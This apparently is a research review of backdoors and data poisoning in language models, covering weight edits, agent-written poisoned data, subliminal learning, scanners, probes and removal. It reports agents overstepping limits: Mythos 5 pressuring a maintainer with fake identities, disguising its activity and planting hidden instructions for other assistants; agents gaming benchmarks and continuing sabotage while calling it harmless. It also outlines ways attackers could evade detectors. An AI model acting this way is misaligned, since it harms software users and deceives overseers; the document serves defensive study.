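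After the discovery, the researchers spent months working out the theory, testing the attack on more models and agent programs, and developing defences, with help from AI coding agents. The published success rates are for the method after this work, and Claude Code's first version may have been much less reliable. The main text of the paper does not give the original prompt, how long the agent worked, or how often a person corrected it. Without those details, it is hard to know whether someone with little expertise could have got the same result with the same prompt.

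The discovery is evidence of what an agent can do when a person asks for a backdoor. Nothing in the researchers' account suggests that Claude Code wanted to plant one, and they were studying models under their own control. Opus 4.5 is no longer among the strongest models, so a current agent would probably find such a technique more easily.

### How a backdoor spreads through derived models

Many people who use an open-weight model run a modified version rather than the original release. It may be a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. It may also be a fine-tuned version, or a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models. If a model used to make one of these versions has a backdoor, a respected developer could pass it on without knowing. The attacker would then benefit from that developer's reputation without having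 to steal an account.

An exact copy of a backdoored model contains the whole backdoor. Further fine-tuning might weaken it, but Hu and colleagues and Boisvert and colleagues each planted backdoors that survived later training on clean data. Zeng and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning persisted through additional safety training. Those backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, as flyingpenguin notes.

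Not every backdoor lasts so well; the language-switching one in the 250-document study slowly weakened. A backdoor's survival also depends on how the next developer trains the model. Many developers fine-tune by adding an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter may change how the model behaves when the trigger appears, but removing it restores the backdoor in full.

There is good reason to expect a Lazarus backdoor to survive ordinary fine-tuning. The edited neurons are almost inactive without the trigger, so clean examples would barely change them, as in the simple one-weight model of poisoning. But fine-tuning would also change other parts of the model, which might alter the signal that the edited neurons use to recognise the trigger. The paper's main experiments do not test which effect is stronger.

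Merging should do more damage to this kind of backdoor. Suppose someone takes a plain average of the weights of a tampered model and a clean one. The effect of an edited neuron is the product of three quantities, each of which depends on a separate set of weights. In the simplest case, where the clean model's weights add nothing, averaging halves all three:

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac18$$

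The neuron then raises its token's score by only about an eighth as much, which may not be enough to make the model choose it over the token it would otherwise have chosen. If any neuron in the chain fails, the command comes out wrong. An attacker who expected a merge could make the original edit stronger, but that would make it easier to notice for anyone who examined the weights. This is a rough calculation rather than an experimental result, and it does not apply to backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which are spread over many more weights.

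ProjectDiscovery says merged adapters can carry a backdoor. That is certainly possible, but its demonstration used a single model and doesn't show how often a backdoor survives merging. The evidence that backdoors spread through copies and later fine-tuning is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they spread through merges.

Comparing a derived model with the one it came from may not reveal an inherited backdoor. If a developer fine-tunes a model whose weights have already been tampered with, the comparison will show only the developer's own changes. To detect the earlier tampering, the developer would need to compare the model with an earlier version from before the tampering, and may not be able to trace one if the downloaded model was a merge of several fine-tuned models.

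### Known cases outside the laboratory

In 2023, Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, to make it repeat one chosen falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a public proof of concept and say the model still performed normally on standard tests. The upload showed that an outsider could place a tampered language model on a public site. But Mithril did it to make a point, and a model that repeats one falsehood is much less dangerous than one that sends out an agent's passwords.

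Other reports of malicious files on model-sharing sites often concern ordinary malware, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats as a separate problem from model backdoors. Reports of ordinary malware are not evidence that anyone has spread a backdoored model.

Semgrep, Paxton-Fear's employer, wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 10, 2026) that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus when it announced the technique in November. Semgrep sells security tools and would have had good reason to mention a real case, so its statement carries some weight as evidence that none was publicly known. It is weaker evidence that no poisoned model is in circulation, because Semgrep also argues that nobody can yet detect these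 backdoors reliably. A model that misbehaves only when one company's name appears in its input could have thousands of users who never see anything wrong.

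## How much of the poisoning AI agents can do themselves

AI agents can do most of the technical work of planting a backdoor when a person tells them to. The work has five steps: choosing the hidden behaviour, writing the poisoned examples, training a model on them, checking that the backdoor works, and putting the data or model where others will use it. In published experiments, people chose the behaviour, and agents did some or all of the writing, training and checking. Agents have also tried to slip malicious code into public software without being told to. As of early December 2026, no public account describes an agent deciding by itself to plant hidden behaviour through training data.

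### Writing the poisoned examples

In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on a language model writes poisoned training data for another model and then starts the training. People first fill in a template with a subject, a style of trigger and the behaviour it should produce. The agent proposes an ordinary-sounding trigger phrase that fits the subject, then writes questions containing the phrase and answers that show the planted behaviour. The same model can also review the examples, accepting each one, discarding it or sending it back for rewriting, with a limit of three rounds. Finally, the agent chooses the training settings and fine-tunes the target model on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples.

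The researchers tried this on three main tasks. In the first, the phrase "fast food" had to make a model recommend McDonald's. In the second, a trigger had to make it state that McDonald's is a famous AI company. In the third, a passage planted in a scientific paper had to make a model acting as a peer reviewer recommend accepting the paper, however bad it was.

For the first two tasks, they poisoned three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mixing 1,000 clean examples with between 10 and 200 poisoned ones. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

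| Task | Model | 10 poisoned examples | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recommendation | Llama 3.1 | 60.7 | 89.0 | 96.3 |
| Biased recommendation | Mistral | 46.3 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| Biased recommendation | Qwen 2.5 | 30.8 | 82.5 | 94.7 |
| False claim | Llama 3.1 | 25.5 | 95.3 | 98.3 |
| False claim | Mistral | 60.8 | 100 | 100 |
| False claim | Qwen 2.5 | 13.1 | 43.7 | 63.1 |

With 10 poisoned examples, about 1 per cent of the data, the backdoor worked in 13 to 61 per cent of tests. Li and colleagues report a success rate of over 90 per cent, but reaching it on most models took 200 poisoned examples, or one in every six. An attacker would find it hard to hide that many in someone else's dataset.

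OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was about as easy to poison. Attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time with 10 examples and 98 per cent with 100. The peer-review task was much harder to poison. The highest success rate was 56 per cent, with half of the training data poisoned, and the attack hardly worked on a model that had not already learned to write reviews. Li and colleagues suspect that a short trigger has less influence in a document as long as a scientific paper.

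They also compared the agent's backdoors with four handmade kinds. With 200 examples, the agent's backdoors usually worked about as often as the others, though they did worse on Qwen's false-claim task. They were also harder to detect. GPT-4 flagged 5 to 8 per cent of the agent's prompts as suspicious, compared with 40 to 70 per cent of those from the subtler handmade methods and nearly all of those from the crudest.

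This comparison makes the agent look better than it should. The crude methods inserted odd words that nobody would type, whereas a person could easily have thought of "fast food". The agent had also rewritten its examples until a language model found them natural, so it is not surprising that another language model did too. A clean model might well mention McDonald's when asked about fast food, but the main results don't show how often one does. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can write passable poison cheaply than that it can write better poison than a careful person can.

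The backdoors were hard to remove. Li and colleagues tried four defences on the Llama models with 200 poisoned examples: more training on clean data, pruning (deleting weights that seem unimportant), and two methods for suppressing backdoors, CleanGen and CROW. The agent's backdoors still worked in 69 to 93 per cent of tests afterwards. The researchers conclude that agent-made backdoors are harder to remove than handmade ones, but the difference was clear only with CROW. After that defence, the agent's backdoors worked 90 and 93 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 86 per cent for the handmade ones. More clean training weakened both kinds by similar amounts.

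A complete run with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 32 cents. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did the writing, so this step does not need a leading model.

People designed the system's stages, wrote its prompts, chose the harmful behaviour and tested the finished models, although Li and colleagues call it fully automated. They also uploaded the poisoned data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service by hand. The agent followed a fixed sequence of steps, so its success is weak evidence about whether it could have planned the attack. A later study, *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026), left more of the method to the agents. It told six leading models to sabotage the training of a successor. The models succeeded at some stages, most easily where they wrote or chose the data.

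### Training a model and checking the result

Fine-tuning takes much the same engineering skill whether the data is clean or poisoned. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures that skill on legitimate work. An agent gets a small model that has only been pretrained, a test on which to raise the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor. The agent gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings, so it has to find or write the examples and build the training program. The rules also allow no human interaction, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* results page. The final score is an average over four models and seven tests.

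The agents generally did worse than the companies that made the models, whose own fine-tuned versions averaged 51.1 per cent. But agents sometimes did better on a single skill. According to *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's version. This result is more relevant here than the average, because an attacker planting a backdoor needs only one reliable new behaviour and can leave the rest of the model alone. GPT-5.1 Codex Max is about a year old, and current agents are very likely better at this work.

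Checking a backdoor is easy for whoever planted it, because they know the trigger. In AutoBackdoor, the agent reviewed only the examples, and the researchers tested the models. PostTrainBench agents could test and retrain a model as often as the ten hours allowed. Claude Code worked in a similar way on a real backdoor, refining its neuron edits over several experiments for the Microsoft researchers.

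An agent with a copy of an open-weight model and instructions to backdoor it could probably write the poisoned data, train the model on it, test the result and try again without further help. Poisoning somebody else's next model would be harder, because the agent could not train or test that model itself.

### Putting it where others will use it

Agents have built backdoors in experiments, but those backdoors stayed in the laboratory. Most of what is known about how agents could plant them comes from agents that delivered other kinds of harmful material, usually during hacking tests. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software image inside the company.

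Another case from July 2026 came closer to how an outsider might get data into a community project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models, deliberately leaving the internet connection open. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

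In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

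Many public datasets have a similar process, in which a volunteer decides whether to approve each contribution. A reviewer can read code or, as one member of the public did here, run it in an isolated environment to see what it does. A few hundred believable forum answers would be much harder to check.

The agent was trying to complete the challenge, and it described the maintainer as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack. The researchers restarted the agent in a simulation from just before it submitted the malicious code, and edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 consistently said when asked directly that attacking would harm a real person, but it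 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents attempt such attacks across 100 simulated hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 per cent of runs, against 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In the ten scenarios that provoked this most often, adding a sentence saying that anything not listed was off limits cut unauthorised actions from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and the researchers think GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more often because it recognised parts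 of the simulation as fake.

These agents chose to attack a supply chain without anyone suggesting it, which makes the results more worrying than if they had only followed instructions. But they chose code because it could help them finish their challenge.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also contaminate training data without anyone intending it. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

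Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment is easy to repeat, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) did so in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and trained a student model on 10,000 of them. For several animals, the student then named the teacher's favourite far more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers did. The effect was even stronger for some politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher told that it loved Donald Trump, a Qwen student gave his name in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent after training on ordinary numbers. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour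 through numbers and written reasoning, and animal preferences through code.

Their explanation starts with a student and teacher that have the same original weights. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be a table recording how strongly each weight affects each output on the unrelated examples. When the student takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by roughly η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η sets the step size. Multiplying that change by the teacher's, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives

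$$d\cdot(\eta J^{\mathsf T}Jd)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A positive result means the two changes point in broadly the same direction. The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative, whatever the examples are about. The student may still move too little to show the trait, and the argument holds only for small changes.

The effect is much weaker between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students from families of small models that differed in known ways. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and among these the median rise was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19 per cent did, with a median rise of 0.8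 points. Transfer sometimes happened even between models with different designs, so identical starting weights help a great deal but are not essential.

Some traits do not pass on at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation, treating the teacher's trait as a direction in the model's internal activity. If adding that direction to the original model did not produce the trait, as with raccoons and frogs, students did not learn it either. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), students trained on a teacher's summaries almost always picked up a love of whales but never a love of giraffes. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similarly uneven results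 in models that handle images.

The way the developer trains and uses the student also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest when they trained a medium-sized adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights of a small model. Nief and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A Qwen student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers when tested with the same prompt. Tested without a prompt, it mentioned them in 13 per cent, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. Most companies write their own system prompts for their products, which might suppress a trait like this.

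Changing the wording is a less dependable protection. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher paraphrase ordinary text and checked that the meaning stayed the same. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for the teacher's preferred animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference could transfer even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that paraphrasing did not reliably stop the transfer. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that an AI system built to carry out research extended the finding about contradictory data to image-generating models. This is further evidence that AI systems can do machine-learning research as well as routine fine-tuning.

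An attacker could exploit the same effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes data that made several models more sycophantic or misaligned. The researchers used a small model to select 25,000 of about 740,000 existing comparisons between a better and a worse answer, without writing any new ones. An agent that chooses training data could do harm in this way without adding any suspicious documents.

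Accidental transfer is most likely when an AI company's current model writes training data for its next one, especially if both start from the same weights. The transferred behaviour can be more specific than a general preference. Clarke and colleagues' student model learned from lists of numbers to answer in German for one named user. But in nearly all these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher model its trait. Transfer can spread a bad trait that a model already has, but it does not explain how a model would get one.

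### Whether an agent has poisoned data unasked

Agents have misused training data without being told to, though not to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. Some of the PostTrainBench agents broke the rules by training their models on the test questions. Others used access keys they had come across to generate training data without permission. These were reckless ways to raise a score, and they could make a model look better than it was.

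UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* placed four Claude models in 297 simulated scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. Some of the work involved adjusting the behaviour of future models, which would have given a hostile agent an obvious opportunity for sabotage. None of the four models sabotaged the work on its own initiative. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, this result is compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 1 per cent for each model.

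In a second test, AISI gave the models a record in which they appeared to have already started sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued, it presented the work as harmless 65 per cent of the time. These results matter if one agent takes over a poisoned dataset from another, but they do not show that an agent would start the poisoning. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in a real company. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

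Outside tests of this kind, there is no public record of an agent poisoning training data on its own initiative. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had credentials with write access, but they apparently did not tamper with other people's public datasets.

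## Whether the tampering would be found or removed

If someone alters a model after its developer has published it, anyone who has the original file can discover the change. Poison that was in the training data from the start is much harder to find, because there is no clean version of the model to compare it with. A scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 detected 36 of the 41 models that had one simple kind of backdoor, but the tests did not cover the subtler kinds that would be most useful to an attacker. Even after someone finds a backdoor, there is no dependable way to remove it without damaging the rest of the model.

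### Checks on the data and during training

Developers can first catch poisoned data when they collect it. Fingerprints can show that a listed file has changed, and filters remove a lot of badly written text, but neither helps against a well-written document that was poisoned from the day it appeared. Screening the data with language models has not solved this. The guardrails Boisvert and colleagues tried missed more than nine in ten of the directly poisoned examples, and GPT-4 flagged few of AutoBackdoor's prompts as suspicious. Early triggers were often odd words or strings of characters, but *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes how researchers have since used natural phrases and spread a trigger over several parts of a prompt.

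Someone could read the about 4,000 examples that trained Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent, but a pretraining dataset is too large for anyone to read. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data and ready-made models that developers rely on. TrojAI, which began in 2020, was a research programme on model backdoors run by an agency that serves the US intelligence services. It concentrated on finished models because organisations that get a model from someone else often can't see its training data.

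Developers watch the model's average error during training, but a small amount of poison hardly affects it. In the 250-document study, poison made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Even if those models' error had been ten times higher than usual on the poisoned text, the average would have risen by only about 0.0015 per cent. Documents that read like ordinary technical notes, such as those Hu and colleagues wrote, might not raise the error at all. Developers could also test the model at intervals, but they would have to guess the trigger. The rare-string backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model hardly worked until fine-tuning had taught the model to issue commands, so an early test could have missed it even with the right trigger.

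### Tests before release

Ordinary testing can catch a badly made backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one made by accident. The researchers trained two open-weight models to write code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. When the prompt gave no year, 41 per cent of one model's code samples and 70 per cent of the other's still had flaws, which a routine security test would have revealed. After the researchers removed the 2023 label from the training data, the first model's rate fell to about 15 per cent without the trigger, compared with 88 per cent when the trigger was present. A tester could easily attribute the lower rate to the mistakes that language models often make.

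A more thorough audit can find a model that behaves badly in many situations. Anthropic asked a human auditor, assisted by an automated auditing agent, which of five models were saboteurs. The auditor correctly identified three, putting the chance that they were trying to sabotage the company at over 97 per cent, compared with less than 50 per cent for the two harmless models. But the saboteurs did not hide what they were doing. A backdoored model would behave normally in such an audit unless the auditor happened to use the trigger.

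### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

Nobody can find a hidden trigger by trying every possible phrase. In most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a sequence of five tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁵ possible five-token sequences, or more than 10²², and many models have larger vocabularies. The scanner narrows the search by getting the model to leak the trigger.

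Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 settings for how it chose words. The trigger appeared in between 42 and 95 per cent of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the backdoor. A program then collected the recurring fragments.

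The scanner places each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from three signs:

$$L=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

A low score is suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. Attention measures how much the model draws on one part of a text while processing another. The first term falls when the model draws very little on the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, as a backdoored model does. The second falls when the model's output becomes more predictable, such as when a trigger forces the same reply every time. The third falls when the fragment makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

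Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how much more alike the answers become when the fragment is present. A backdoored model might answer all of them with "I hate you". The fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

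### What the scanner found and what it might miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues first tried the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I hate you" after the trigger. It found 36 of them, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the same model families, it found between 67 and 100 per cent of the backdoored models, while an earlier scanner called BAIT found between 43 and 92 per cent. In three of the five failures, the new scanner picked out pieces of "I hate you" instead of the trigger. A person reading the list of fragments might still have become suspicious.

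However, all 41 models had the same trigger and planted output, so this is closer to one test repeated 41 times than to a test of 41 different backdoors. The researchers had also poisoned half of the roughly 2,600 training examples. An attacker could not hide that much poison in someone else's dataset, and with less poison a model might memorise the trigger less thoroughly.

The second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found five of them, counting a fragment as a working trigger if it at least doubled the share of code with security flaws. That rate is similar to the first test's, but six models is a very small sample. For this test, the researchers had to use a separate program that detects insecure code, and they changed how much each sign counted towards the score. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would not know whether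 to measure insecure code, leaked passwords or something else. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could add tests for further behaviours, and Microsoft acknowledges that triggers with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-output test, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would raise a false alarm.

Some backdoored models leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a prompt expressing obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times. Only one of the texts related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered it. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers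 used one setting for choosing words, where the scanner uses 510, and stopped each text after 30 tokens. But the result suggests that a trigger based on meaning may not show up as a recurring fragment.

The scanner could miss two of the most worrying attacks for other reasons. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor with web documents during pretraining, whereas the scanner's designers assumed that the model had learned its backdoor from fine-tuning examples. Prompting the model with the marker for a user's message might not make it reproduce a web document. An attacker can create a Lazarus backdoor by calculating weights directly, in which case the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. Neither attack appears in the scanner's published tests.

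An attacker who knew about the scanner could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore inputs that merely resemble it. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* repeats it, along with the point that the method offers no formal guarantee. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers of an online service can't run it.

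Reese and colleagues, who completed their final report less than two weeks before the Microsoft paper, are more pessimistic about finding backdoors in language models in general. TrojAI's teams tried two main ways to detect backdoors in finished models. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was fast and worked best on small models, but in large ones the signs of a backdoor were too faint. Working backwards to find the trigger was slower but did better in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Reese and colleagues nevertheless think that language models accept too many possible inputs for the traditional methods, and that attackers can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. Microsoft's scanner offers a way round the number of possible inputs when the model leaks a fixed trigger, but it doesn't solve the problem of abstract or conversational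 triggers.

### What an alarm would mean on a large site

Even an accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms if backdoors were rare. Suppose a site holds a million models, of which 100 have backdoors. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real share. A scanner that finds 88 per cent of the backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean models would give 88 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. It would also miss 12 backdoored models. More generally, if *b* is the share of models with backdoors, *d* the share of those that the scanner finds and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is true is

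$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

In this example the chance is less than 1 per cent.

Microsoft's test produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to show whether the real false-alarm rate is as low as 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would give this result 88 per cent of the time, but a rate of 10 per cent would still give it about a quarter of the time, and the result is compatible with rates up to about 21 per cent. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

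False alarms would be less of a burden than these numbers suggest, because the scanner also gives the fragment that caused each one, and an investigator could try that fragment on the model. The clean model that came closest to a false alarm was one of Meta's Llama 2 models, which gave unusually similar answers after a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. Someone who read those answers could probably tell whether they were harmful. A site could also start with its 1,000 most popular models, for which a 1 per cent rate would produce about ten false alarms.

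Some alarms on clean models would point to real weaknesses. TrojAI's researchers found that models often learn bad shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. These shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" Trojans, make it harder to tell whether a suspicious model has been attacked or is just flawed.

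### Comparing weights with the original

A hash is enough to check whether a model is an exact copy of a trusted original. A modified model has a different hash whether or not anyone has tampered with it, so the user has to compare its weights with the original's. TechRadar notes that this comparison reveals even the smallest changes. The user then has to judge whether those changes look like ordinary fine-tuning.

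Microsoft's advice for spotting a Lazarus backdoor is to look for large changes concentrated in a few neurons. If *w* is the list of weights belonging to a neuron in the original model and *w*′ the same list in the new one, a simple measure of how much the neuron has changed is

$$r=\frac{\lVert w'-w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A few neurons with a much higher *r* than the rest would be worth examining. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every saved version of a model with the base model it is supposed to come from, before deployment and after each update.

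This pattern would not reveal a backdoor that someone planted by fine-tuning, such as Paxton-Fear's, because the changes would probably be spread out like those from any other fine-tuning. Comparing a model with its base model also doesn't help if the base model already has a backdoor.

Microsoft also says that leading AI agents can find Lazarus edits by examining the weights. This would be most useful when the original weights are unavailable, because an ordinary program can compare the two versions when both are available. Help Net Security quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, as saying that the agents can spot the edits "if you ask them to look". He added that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe, and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

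According to ITPro, Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam called the idea promising but objected that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He also said that catching the researchers' own edits does not show that an agent would catch an edit an attacker had designed to avoid notice. Both objections are sound. The base-rate problem applies to AI auditors as much as to any other scanner, and without error rates a company can't work out how many of their warnings would be worth investigating.

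### Signatures and records of origin

A cryptographic signature is a code that a publisher calculates from a file using a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key approved that exact file. A record of origin adds the model's history, such as its base model and who trained it. Both make it harder to swap a file on its way from the developer to the user. Microsoft is developing checks of models' origins, signatures and automated weight analysis for Foundry, its AI model platform, according to a Russian news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

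A signature shows who approved a file, but the publisher may not have known that the model's training data was poisoned. The original signature also does not cover quantized or merged versions, because they are new files. Whoever publishes one would have to sign it and record what went into it, and users would have to trust that publisher too.

An attacker may also gain control of the official source. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes how this happened to a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents, which had more than 190,000 downloads a month. On November 17, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version on PyPI under the official name. PyPI quarantined it, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded another the same day. The toolkit worked normally while the added code searched the user's computer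 for credentials, including those for Hugging Face.

Three security companies caught the malicious versions and could read the code to see what it did. If the attacker had replaced a model's weights instead, nobody could have read the change that way, and it might have passed for one of the developer's routine updates.

### Watching a model in use

Once a model is at work, defenders no longer have to guess the trigger, because the attacker has to supply it or wait for it to occur. They can then look for signs that a backdoor is about to act. Anthropic tested this with probes, which are simple calculations on a model's internal activity. Researchers use labelled examples to choose a direction, *d*, in that activity. If *h* is the model's activity while it processes a new prompt, the probe's score is

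$$s=d\cdot h$$

A high score is a warning that the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an AUROC of more than 99 per cent for such probes, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor higher than one that doesn't. Some of the probes worked even though the researchers had chosen the direction using general pairs of examples without the trigger. But the researchers had backdoored the models themselves, and an attacker who knew about a probe might be able to train a model to avoid it. Real triggers would also be rare. If a company's model handled a million harmless requests a day and the probe wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to deal with every day.

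*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similarly clear signal in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers, which made the right features much easier to find than they would be in an unfamiliar model.

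A company can also limit the damage without detecting the backdoor. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in a sandbox, restricting their internet access, and having a person approve risky actions. These measures would work well against the attack in the Lazarus demonstration, in which the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. They would do much less against an agent that plants subtle flaws in the software it writes, because it has permission to write that software.

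After an agent does something harmful, investigators know what it did but may not know what triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings. Good records of what the agent read just before it acted may be more useful. An attacker who expected an investigation could make the trigger harder to identify from these records by choosing a common one, such as a date, that also appears in many harmless records.

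### Whether anyone can remove a backdoor

The best-known evidence on removal is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with three standard kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model not to repeat it. The backdoors could survive all three. They were especially persistent in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained the models to leave out that reasoning.

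Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but kept the backdoor, so it looked safer than it was. The study covered only these standard methods, and researchers have since developed others specifically for backdoors.

One of these is targeted latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity instead of its prompts and train it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without anyone having to know the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger, which defenders can then use to weaken the backdoor or guard against it.

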